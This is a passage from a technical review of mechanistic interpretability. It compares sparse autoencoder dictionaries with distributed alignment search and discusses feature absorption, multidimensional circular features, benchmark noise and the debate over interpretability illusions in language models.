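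### Latents that contain other latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether some intermediate width would give each feature exactly one latent. In SAE stitching, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents in the smaller SAE, while others improved its performance, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They also trained meta-SAEs, which take the decoder directions of another SAE as inputs, and found that latents of the larger SAEs were often combinations of latents from a smaller one.

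A wider dictionary adds missing features, but some of its latents combine features that a smaller dictionary keeps separate. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which a meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into components such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Swapping the Einstein latent to change the nationality would also change the profession.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, however, offers some evidence that indivisible features do exist. In two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, SAEs of increasing size recovered a growing set of stable features. Both findings can be true, since a dictionary can contain stable features and composite ones. A causal variable is then easy to swap only if it corresponds to stable features.

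### Distortions that a mask can and cannot overcome

A mask should be able to handle splitting. If "Western Europe" and "Eastern Europe" latents both write the Europe direction, a mask that includes both changes the continent correctly. Splitting still makes the mask harder to train, because each narrow latent is active on fewer examples. It does more harm when an edit replaces a single latent, as in the indirect-object task, where SAEs split the order of the two names across ten or more latents. *MIB* allowed the mask to include any number of latents, and SAE latents still trailed DAS. Splitting alone therefore cannot explain that result, unless it does so by making the mask harder to train.

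No mask over the absorbed dictionary could produce Asia + France from Paris and Tokyo, so absorption could explain a gap that remains after a good search for a mask. Absorption should do the most harm to variables at the top of a hierarchy, such as continent, because every country and city implies one. On Gemma-2, however, continent is the variable on which SAE latents beat neurons.

Absorption could plausibly affect the other variables in *MIB* too, since they may also sit at the top of hierarchies. Adding 7 and 5 in the units column always produces a carry, so a latent for that pair of digits could absorb the carry direction. In lettered questions, D is nearly always the fourth option, so a latent for D could absorb the position. But if absorption is possible for almost every variable, it doesn't explain why SAEs do well on the continent. Measuring absorption rates for these variables in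 the dictionaries that *MIB* used would settle whether absorption accounts for the results.

### Nested dictionaries

If absorption lowers interchange scores, SAEs trained to avoid it should score higher. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs made of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation with only the first m latents. The loss adds up the losses of all the levels:

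Σ β_m (‖x − x̂_m‖² + λ S_m)

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and S_m is their sparsity penalty. The weights β_m equal 1 in the standard version. Suppose the smallest level contains the Europe latent but not the France latent. If the Europe latent is active on Paris, this level misses only v and has a squared error of 1. If the Europe latent is inactive, the level misses u + v and the error is 2. Absorption therefore increases the reconstruction error, which it does not do in an ordinary SAE.

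However, the smallest level is itself a very narrow SAE, so it tends to hedge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that absorption subtracts the France direction from the Europe latent's encoder, while hedging adds it. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner level a weight of 0.25 made the two effects nearly cancel, and the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma-2 2B, they trained SAEs with five levels and gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, though no single weight can balance every feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also does not ensure that different training runs find the same features.

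*SAEBench* measured absorption and a version of the *RAVEL* test on the same SAEs, which allows an indirect check of whether the two are related. The main comparison covered seven designs with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. Among SAEs with 40 to 200 active latents per token, the Matryoshka design scored best on both tests. It led on absorption by 30 to 40 per cent. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in every design, but only slightly in the Matryoshka one.

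Lower absorption is a natural explanation for the Matryoshka design's *RAVEL* result, but nesting also changes how general the latents are and how many of them carry a concept. Better reconstruction cannot explain the result, because the Matryoshka design reconstructed activations less well than several designs that it beat. Its lead over other designs disappeared on many tests when more than 200 latents were active.

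SAEs with more active latents had less absorption and better *RAVEL* scores, which were highest above 400 active latents. *SAEBench* suggests that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent. This fits the absorption explanation, but denser SAEs also reconstruct activations more accurately, which would improve *RAVEL* scores with or without absorption. A cleaner test would compare SAEs with equal density and reconstruction error but different absorption rates.

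### Which differences exceed the noise

Small differences between SAEs' scores could come from random choices in the evaluation. Chanin (2026) ran each *SAEBench* test five times on the same GemmaScope SAE with different random seeds in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The scores from two single runs must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores to be distinguishable at the 95 per cent level.

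| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RAVEL*, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| *RAVEL*, Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last two tests remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Spurious correlation removal starts from a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender, and checks whether removing the latents for one attribute corrects the classifier. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier.

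The Disentangle score can therefore distinguish SAEs that differ by half a point on a scale of 100, while the Cause score can distinguish them only if they differ by 7.5 points. The Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Isolation, so if Isolation had stayed constant, the variation in Cause would have given the average a standard deviation of 0.0095, almost ten times the observed value. Isolation must have fallen by nearly as much as Cause rose. Different runs of mask training apparently produce different trade-offs between the two, much as adding the France latent to the mask for Paris improves Cause but lowers Isolation. Other kinds of entanglement would produce the same trade-off, so this is not specific evidence of absorption.

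Chanin also trained four Matryoshka variants, each with three random seeds. The Disentangle score gave a small but detectable indication of which variant was better. On Cause, a different variant came out best with each seed, so comparing similar SAEs on a single run of that test would mostly measure chance.

When spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation used 500 latents, scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either test. This weakens the support for the Matryoshka design in *SAEBench* and for the reweighted version in *Feature Hedging*, but it does not affect the design's *RAVEL* result. The audit did not cover the absorption measure, because that measure is meant to diagnose one specific failure. Chanin also could not check *RAVEL* against known features, because the synthetic data have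 no language model to intervene on. The Disentangle score's low noise shows that it is repeatable, but not that it rewards dictionaries for finding the model's own features.

### Dictionaries with nearly perpendicular directions

Absorption also makes the latents' decoder directions more similar. In the obvious dictionary, the Europe and France latents write perpendicular directions, u and v. After absorption they write u and u + v, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) adds a penalty for high cosine similarity between latents, which should discourage absorption. But if the model's own directions for two concepts overlap, the penalty pushes the latents away from the correct directions.

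Korznikov and colleagues report that the method reduced absorption by 65 per cent, improved spurious correlation removal by 6 per cent, and performed about as well as ordinary SAEs on other downstream tasks. If absorption were the main obstacle to using SAEs, such a large reduction should have brought a larger benefit. Chanin's audit also found the test behind the 6 per cent gain unreliable. These figures do not include an interchange score, so they are only indirect evidence about the gap between SAEs and DAS.

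Whether a perpendicularity penalty discourages absorption depends on which vectors it applies to. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) discourages duplicate latents with a penalty that pushes each general latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others. The absorbed dictionary in the France example already satisfies this condition. The Europe latent's encoder direction, u − v, is perpendicular to the France latent's decoder direction, u + v, and the France latent's encoder direction, v, is perpendicular to the Europe latent's decoder direction, u. A penalty of this kind therefore does not push training to undo the absorption in this example.

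Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, fine-tuned an SAE on mathematical problems with an orthogonality penalty, which discourages overlap between decoder directions. They inserted the SAE in the middle of Gemma-2 2B and then fine-tuned the language model around it. To test the penalty, they identified 12 latents for first names and swapped them while the model solved word problems. When they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman but still reached the correct answer of 624 pages. Stronger penalties made such swaps more isolated without reducing the model's accuracy on mathematics. But the fine-tuning may have taught the language model to use separate directions that it did not use before, whereas DAS has to find directions in a model that stays fixed.

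## Variables that occupy several dimensions

Splitting and absorption distort concepts that could each have their own direction, but some variables need more than one. Their values lie around a circle or along another curve that needs a plane or a larger subspace. Each SAE latent writes along one line, so an SAE needs several latents to represent such a variable, while DAS can swap the whole subspace at once. If the variables in localisation tasks have this shape, this difference could explain part of the gap.

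### Days and months in circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a point in d-dimensional space to each input on which the feature is active. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that satisfy at least one of two conditions:

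- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)
- the feature is a mixture of two cases that never overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them.

A feature with several dimensions is reducible if a rotation and shift can split it into parts that are independent, or into parts that are not active at the same time (a mixture). Otherwise it is irreducible. Latitude and longitude could form a reducible feature because they could vary independently. Dog breeds with one direction each are a mixture, since a dog of one breed has a value of zero for the others. A feature whose values can lie anywhere on a circle is irreducible. Whichever way the axes are turned, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and neither coordinate stays at zero.

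Real activations rarely fit these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also defined graded versions. One is the lowest mutual information between the coordinates across all rotations, and the other is the largest share of points that lie within a narrow band around a line.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched for irreducible multidimensional features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. All three ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on a combination of two measures of irreducibility.

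Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10. GPT-2 also has the circles, so a circle in the activations does not imply that the model can calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues located the circle with a linear probe trained on the five largest principal components. They then changed the day at its own token, for example from Monday to Thursday, by moving the point to Thursday's position and setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than swapping all five components. Moving the point to positions on and off the circle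 showed that Mistral reads the day mainly from the angle. The plane is therefore enough to determine the day, but the experiment does not measure Isolation because it overwrites everything else in the activation.

The SAE's latents had also located this plane. At layer 8 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention in the plane that the weekday latents spanned. They measured the original answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the new answer's, so lower is better. The result was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the principal-component plane. When they applied the layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the principal-component plane gave 0.03. A dictionary can thus contain a two-dimensional variable that none of its latents represents alone.

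### Dense variables

A dense variable, one that is active on most inputs, causes a different problem. Suppose a model represents how formal a text is as a positive or negative value along one direction at every token. DAS could swap this value using a single direction. But in an SAE that keeps 32 latents active per token, formality would take up one of the 32 at almost every token. Training can avoid this by adding the formality typical of legal text to latents that are already active on legal text. This requires no extra active latents, but then no latent changes formality alone.

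The weekday circle, by contrast, is active on few tokens but needs two dimensions when it is active. Sparsity can make both variables hard to swap, but a larger subspace would help only with the weekdays.

### Swapping a point on a circle

Suppose a variable can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n latents whose directions are evenly spaced around the circle. If only the nearest latent is active, a point is at most an angle of π/n from that latent's direction. The latent can reconstruct only the point's component along that direction, which leaves an error of sin(π/n) for the farthest points.

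| Latents on the circle | Worst error, as a share of the vector's length |
|---|---|
| 4 | 71% |
| 7 | 43% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 63 | 5% |

If the variable has only seven values, seven latents can each point exactly at one, and the error disappears. The table therefore applies to variables with more values than latents. Even weekdays have some intermediate values, since Mistral's representation of "very late on Monday" lies a little towards Tuesday.

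In *MIB*'s version of a swap, errors on both inputs affect the result, which misses its target by e_b − e_s. This difference can be twice the error in the table. With seven latents, for example, the base and counterfactual points can lie 25.7 degrees on either side of the same latent. That latent then has a value of 0.90 on both inputs, so swapping it changes nothing, even though the points are 0.87 apart. A DAS swap of the plane replaces the base point with the counterfactual point exactly, wherever the two lie.

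A mask can imitate the plane swap if the latents reconstruct the variable well and the mask includes all of them. Suppose each day of the week has one latent and the mask leaves out Thursday's. Changing Monday to Thursday then removes Monday and adds nothing, while changing Thursday to Monday leaves both days in the activation. Thursday appears in 12 of the 42 ordered pairs of different days, so omitting its latent makes 29 per cent of the swaps fail.

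A more compact dictionary would use four latents, one for each of the positive and negative directions of two perpendicular axes. Each axis needs two latents because a latent's value cannot be negative. A mask over these four reproduces the plane swap exactly, but most points activate two latents instead of one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement global capture. In local capture, many latents each cover a small part of the curve.

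*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) found 77 latents in an SAE for Mistral-7B that responded to at least one month name and seldom to other text. A mask that changes the month might have to include most of them. Rarely active latents provide little signal for training the mask, so spreading a variable over many latents can lower an SAE's score even when a suitable mask exists.

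### When a dictionary keeps adding latents to one curve

A curved variable can also use up latents that other variables need. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. A feature manifold here is the curve or surface on which a multidimensional feature's values lie. If feature i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs and nᵢ latents represent it, training minimises

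Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where N is the number of latents and Lᵢ is the loss on inputs containing the feature, including the sparsity penalty. For a feature with a single direction and a fixed size, one latent removes nearly all the avoidable loss and more latents bring no benefit. For a circle, each extra latent lowers the loss a little further. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with the standard loss on points from a circle, dozens of latents went to the circle before the improvement stopped.

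Suppose a curved variable is active on 10 per cent of tokens, and its loss on those tokens is n^(−0.25) when the SAE uses n latents for it. Increasing n from 100 to 101 lowers the average loss over all tokens by 0.000079. A latent for a new single-direction feature lowers the average loss by about the fraction of tokens on which that feature occurs. If the feature occurs on fewer than one token in 12,700, adding a 101st latent for the curved variable lowers the loss more than adding a latent for the feature.

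In the general version, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and every feature's loss falls as n^(−β). If β is greater than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 6.3 times as many features. In a simulation with one common curved variable and a β far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. A very large dictionary could therefore miss a causal variable, even a one-dimensional one.

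Michaud and colleagues do not claim that this happens in real language models, where both exponents are unknown. They also found that it did not happen when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. There, the SAEs stopped adding latents early. The circles in GPT-2 resemble this case, because the largest component of each group of latents was an intensity that varied the circle's radius. Michaud and colleagues also assume in their model that features are perpendicular and that every latent serves one feature, which absorption violates.

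### Dictionaries made of subspaces

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that every SAE design makes assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, which limit what the SAE can detect. Dalili and Mahdavi change the assumption that each feature has one direction. They give two reasons why ordinary SAEs fragment a d-dimensional feature.

One reason is geometric. Suppose only k latents may be active for the feature, with k smaller than d, and the feature's values fill a region of directions in its subspace. To reconstruct every value of length t with an error of at most ε, the dictionary needs at least

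C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C does not depend on ε. For a plane with one active latent, halving the error doubles this bound, in line with the circle. For six dimensions it multiplies the bound by 32. Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions reconstructs the feature perfectly. Since many SAEs allow dozens of active latents per token, the bound matters only if other features leave too few for this one.

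Dalili and Mahdavi's other reason applies even when a basis is available. They prove that, under the standard sparsity penalty, adding any further direction inside the subspace lowers the loss. For example, suppose an activation of length 1 lies in a plane, halfway between the basis directions v₁ and v₂. The loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the latents' values, where the penalty λ is 0.1.

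| Dictionary | Latent values | Half the squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ and v₂ | 0.607 and 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.121 | 0.131 |
| v₁, v₂ and the diagonal | 0, 0 and 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

Reaching a point on the diagonal with two perpendicular latents takes a larger total latent value than reaching it with one latent along the diagonal. Adding the diagonal latent therefore lowers the sparsity penalty, although it adds nothing to what the dictionary can represent. The proof assumes that values are equally likely in every direction and that the encoder finds the best latent values. It does not cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active, or compare the benefit of the diagonal latent with that of using the same latent for another feature, which is the trade-off Michaud and colleagues model.

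Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA, replaces single latents with K groups of r coordinates. It works as follows.

1. For each group k, compute the coordinates pₖ = Eₖh from the activation h.
2. Keep the s groups whose coordinate vectors are longest, and set the others to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining group's coordinates by its decoder matrix Dₖ and add up the results.

Training minimises the squared error plus λ Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This term discourages a group from using dimensions it does not need. Within an active group, coordinates can be positive or negative, and using several at once incurs no penalty.

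On GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of six coordinates and kept 20 groups active. They compared SASA with three SAE designs that had the same number of decoder directions and about 120 active latents. The table gives percentages for SASA and for the best SAE on each measure.

| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model performance preserved | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 11.3 | 21.7 |
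| Absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9 | 46.4 |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2 | 68.9 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2 | 88.4 |

The families included weekdays, colours and countries. A classifier had to identify a member, such as Tuesday, from one SASA group or up to six SAE latents that detected the family. It scored 94.8 per cent with four SASA groups and 86.7 per cent with 24 SAE latents, so other SAE latents contained much of the information missing from the smaller set.

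The absorption results warrant some caution. For concept families, Dalili and Mahdavi scored a whole SASA group against individual latents, which makes SASA more likely to count as active. The first-letter test used single coordinates for both, and SASA's lead depended on the sparsity. With about 60 active latents, one SAE design had slightly less absorption than SASA. The Matryoshka design, which had the least absorption in *SAEBench*'s comparison on Gemma-2 2B, had the most in this test at 120 active latents.

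A synthetic experiment supports the geometric argument. Each activation contained four features from known subspaces of up to 16 dimensions. An SAE with 64 active latents used about two latents per dimension, as expected if each axis needs a positive and a negative one. With 32 active latents, the number of latents used for a 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647, and the explained variance within that feature's subspace fell from 93 to 47 per cent. Four-dimensional features still used about eight latents. This suggests that an SAE with a fixed number of active latents splits the highest-dimensional features across many latents first, and that it may represent a simple circle with only a few.

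Dalili and Mahdavi also intervened on Mistral-7B. In sentences that should end with a month, removing the activation's component in the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86 to 41 per cent. In sentences where an unrelated noun had replaced the month, adding twice the group's average vector for months raised that probability from 6 to 79 per cent. Results for weekdays were similar, and removing control subspaces of the same size had little effect. These interventions change how likely the model is to name a month. Changing March to June would require moving the activation within the subspace, which an interchange intervention tests.

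### What survives a change of random seed

If a variable fills a subspace, many sets of directions can describe it equally well, and SAE training might produce a different set on each run. DAS avoids this problem because rotating the columns of U within the subspace leaves U Uᵀ unchanged, so every basis gives the same swap.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

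Longer training reduced instability, but about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with the standard penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained less of the variance (83 to 86 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the main design).

Although the unstable latents differed between runs, they covered much of the same activation space. The main directions of one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents almost as well as its own. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the SAEs often choose different bases within shared subspaces. However, the unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768, or roughly 450 to 500. This is less than the 80 per cent for stable latents but far too large to be the subspace of one variable. The finding does not divide the shared region into variables that an experimenter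 could swap.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data in which 80 features had independent directions and 20 shared a plane. Latents for the independent features reappeared across runs almost always, and those for the plane about a quarter of the time. With four evenly spaced directions in a plane, every other direction in it is within 45 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.71) of one of them. Under the matching rule, seven latents spaced evenly around a weekday circle would therefore count as stable in every run, even if each run rotated them differently. The low rate in the synthetic test must have a cause other than rotation, such as too few latents in the plane or latents that point partly out of it.

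Unstable latents also matter little on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often, but removing them still affected reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing the stable ones. Many of the unstable latents responded to word fragments or punctuation. An average over ordinary text could hide a rare task variable, but these results give no particular reason to think that unstable latents contain the variables in *MIB*.

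### Whether dimension explains the gap

In AxBench, ReFT-r1 learned one direction per concept and steered much better than one SAE latent per concept. Both methods used one dimension per concept, so the difference must come from how each direction was trained or chosen. This suggests that a lack of dimensions is not the main weakness of SAEs.

A single supervised direction is also enough to intervene on some linguistic variables. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used one-dimensional DAS on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The sentence "I know who the man liked" can end there because "who" is the object of "liked", but "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Swapping activations along the trained direction between such sentences changes which continuation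 the model predicts. Directions trained on some constructions also worked on others, such as "It was the boy that the man liked", and had much less effect on control tasks. The study did not compare DAS with SAEs.

The results in *MIB* give this explanation mixed support. The carry has two values, so one direction is enough to move between them, yet DAS beat masked SAE latents on the carry in Llama-3.1. Dimension could explain this only if the model stores the carry in a more complicated form, such as part of a curve that represents the sum of the digits. The continent result on Gemma-2 fits the explanation better. If each continent has its own direction, the variable is a mixture, like the dog breeds, and one latent per continent can represent it. But the four positions of a correct answer could also have one direction each, and SAE latents did badly on those.

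*MIB* used 16 dimensions for both the carry and the answer position, so its DAS scores do not show how many dimensions either variable needs. Repeating the experiment with one, two and four dimensions would show this. If DAS kept most of its lead over masked latents on a variable with only one dimension, the number of dimensions could explain little of the gap on that variable.

The closest existing test of a subspace dictionary against DAS used the mixture model of Shafran and colleagues, which has ten local directions per region. The mixture beat large SAEs and often came close to DAS, as expected if grouping directions helps. But grouping may not explain the result, because the mixture also has a different training objective from an SAE and no sparsity penalty, and the mask could select its local directions individually. Comparing mixtures with one and ten directions per region would isolate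 the effect of dimension.

SASA would allow a more direct comparison, because swapping one of its groups closely resembles a DAS swap. If group k is active on both inputs and the base's reconstruction error stays in place, the result is

b′ = b + DₖEₖ (s − b)

where DₖEₖ takes the place of U Uᵀ. Dalili and Mahdavi's steering and removal experiments do not provide an interchange score for this operation. A mask over SASA's groups, trained on the same counterfactual labels as DAS, would show whether subspaces learned without labels can isolate the answer position or the carry.

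## Whether supervision finds structure or adds it

The gap could come from faults in dictionaries, such as splitting, absorption and missing dimensions, but it could also exist because DAS scores higher than it should. The labels may lead DAS to a subspace that the model already uses for the variable, or the search may be flexible enough to build an intervention that produces the right answers but has little to do with how the model normally computes them. In the second case, part of DAS's lead would come from the test itself, and even a dictionary that described the model perfectly would not match its score.

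If DAS finds a subspace that the model already uses, interventions on it should also work on entities and questions outside the training data, and DAS should fail where the model does not represent the variable. If training instead constructs the intervention, its success should depend heavily on the training examples, and more free parameters should make a working intervention easier to find almost anywhere.

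### How much freedom each search has

Suppose DAS looks for a subspace of 164 dimensions, 4 per cent of an activation with 4,096 entries. Each of the 164 directions can tilt towards any of the 3,932 dimensions outside the subspace, while turning the directions within the subspace does not change the swap. The search therefore has

164 × (4,096 − 164) = 644,848

degrees of freedom. A mask over 16,384 latents makes 16,384 yes-or-no choices. Even if each continuous number counted as a single yes-or-no choice, DAS would have 39 times as many.

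Each 16-dimensional subspace in *MIB* has 65,280 degrees of freedom in Llama-3.1 8B. The simplest multiple-choice task has 110 training pairs, and a label that identifies one of four positions carries at most 2 bits, so the labels supply at most 220 bits, too few to determine the subspace or even a mask over 4,096 neurons. A high score on the training pairs would therefore be weak evidence for either method. But DAS reaches 91 per cent for the answer's position on questions outside the training set, which shows that it did more than memorize the training pairs.

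Extra freedom could explain some of DAS's lead over masks, but it cannot explain why SAE latents do badly. A mask over neurons has far fewer options than a mask over latents, yet it does at least as well on most variables in *MIB*. The number of options matters less than whether one of them is suitable. In the four-city example, DAS succeeded with one adjustable angle, while no mask over neurons worked.

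### What labels add to the activations

There is also a theoretical reason to expect labels to help. Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover the variables behind a dataset from the data alone without further assumptions. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates corresponds to one of those variables. The theorem takes two or more independent variables with a joint density

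p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d)

and shows that infinitely many invertible functions f leave this distribution unchanged while making every coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z. A process that generates data from z and one that generates them from f(z) can then produce exactly the same data. A representation that is disentangled for one process is entangled for the other, and collecting more data does not help to choose between them.

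For example, suppose two neurons have independent activations z₁ and z₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution. If a model stored two attributes in these neurons, no number of activations would show whether its later layers read z₁ and z₂ or the scaled sum and difference. A label that gives the correct answer after a swap can show this, because only one choice of directions would change the answer about one attribute without changing the answer about the other.

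The theorem does not cover the sparse features that SAEs assume. It requires a density, so no single value can have positive probability, but a sparse feature is exactly zero on most inputs. Suppose two perpendicular features vary in size and are each independently active on 10 per cent of inputs. Exactly one is active on 18 per cent of inputs and both on 1 per cent, so an activation has 0.2 non-zero coordinates on average. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, an input with only one active feature has two non-zero coordinates, and the average rises to 0.38. The original axes therefore give a sparser representation, and the theorem alone gives no reason to expect an SAE to fail.

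Some ambiguity remains on the 1 per cent of inputs where both features are active. The two values can still have a joint density there, so a non-linear function could mix them without changing their joint distribution. An SAE excludes this because its linear decoder gives each feature a fixed direction, whether or not the other is active.

A more serious problem is that the sparsest description may not be the one the model uses. In the earlier absorption example, the dictionary with an inactive Europe latent was sparser than the one that kept Europe and France apart. The Europe and France features depend on each other, and the theorem covers only independent variables. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) suggests that a similar result should hold without that condition. Some task variables are also sparse only because the task is rare. For example,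 the carry is 1 for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, so it is not sparse within addition problems.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that favours the right solution, and concludes that a method needs either supervision or suitable assumptions about the data. SAEs rely on assumptions, while DAS uses supervision, so some advantage for DAS is unsurprising. But a direction found by DAS may not be part of the model's mechanism, because the labels specify only what the model should output after a swap, and several directions may produce the same output.

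### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can give the right output through a route that the model does not normally use. Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second can affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third carries the signal from the input to the output. The table shows swaps from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

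| What the intervention swaps | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap leaves the third unit at 1 but still produces the output 5. The two inputs differ by 4 in the first unit, and a one-direction swap splits this difference between the first two units, adding 2 to each. The second unit then contributes 2 × 2 to the output. A test based only on outputs would give this direction and the third unit the same perfect score.

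Many directions in a transformer's MLP hidden units have no effect on later layers. GPT-2 Small's MLP has 3,072 hidden units, and its output weights reduce them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for one direction that represents the order of the two names in the indirect-object task. They compared a direction in the hidden units of one MLP with one in the residual stream after the same layer. The base and counterfactual prompts differed only in the order of the names, so successfully swapping the value along the direction makes the model choose the wrong name.

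The table gives the average reduction in the correct name's log-probability lead over the wrong name, and the share of answers that changed to the wrong name. A 100 per cent reduction removes the lead. The "readable part" of a direction is what remains after removing the component that later weights map to zero.

| What the intervention swaps | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
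| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the correct answer, but replacing just one direction in it removes nearly half of that answer's lead. Most of the effect of replacing the one direction disappears without the unreadable component, as in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues call this direction an interpretability illusion. They regard the residual-stream direction as faithful to the model's computation, because most of its effect remains without that component and other experiments on the circuit support it.

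### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first argue that the test for an illusion would also classify the toy network's third unit as one, though both sides accept that this unit carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an unreadable component, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a readable one, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping only the readable component raises the output from 1 to 1.8, instead of to 5.

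This calculation uses the component at its own length, about 0.45, but the formula for swapping a direction requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. In this network, rescaling removes the illusion, since the rescaled component gives an output of 5. But the disputed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 when rescaled, because the output depends on only one direction and both readable components lie along it. Without rescaling, the disputed direction gives 2.6, which is better than the third unit's 1.8. Either way, the test cannot identify the real pathway in this example.

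Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden units would make the disputed direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that a transformer is different because such a rotation would have to mix two separate components, the MLP's units and the residual stream.

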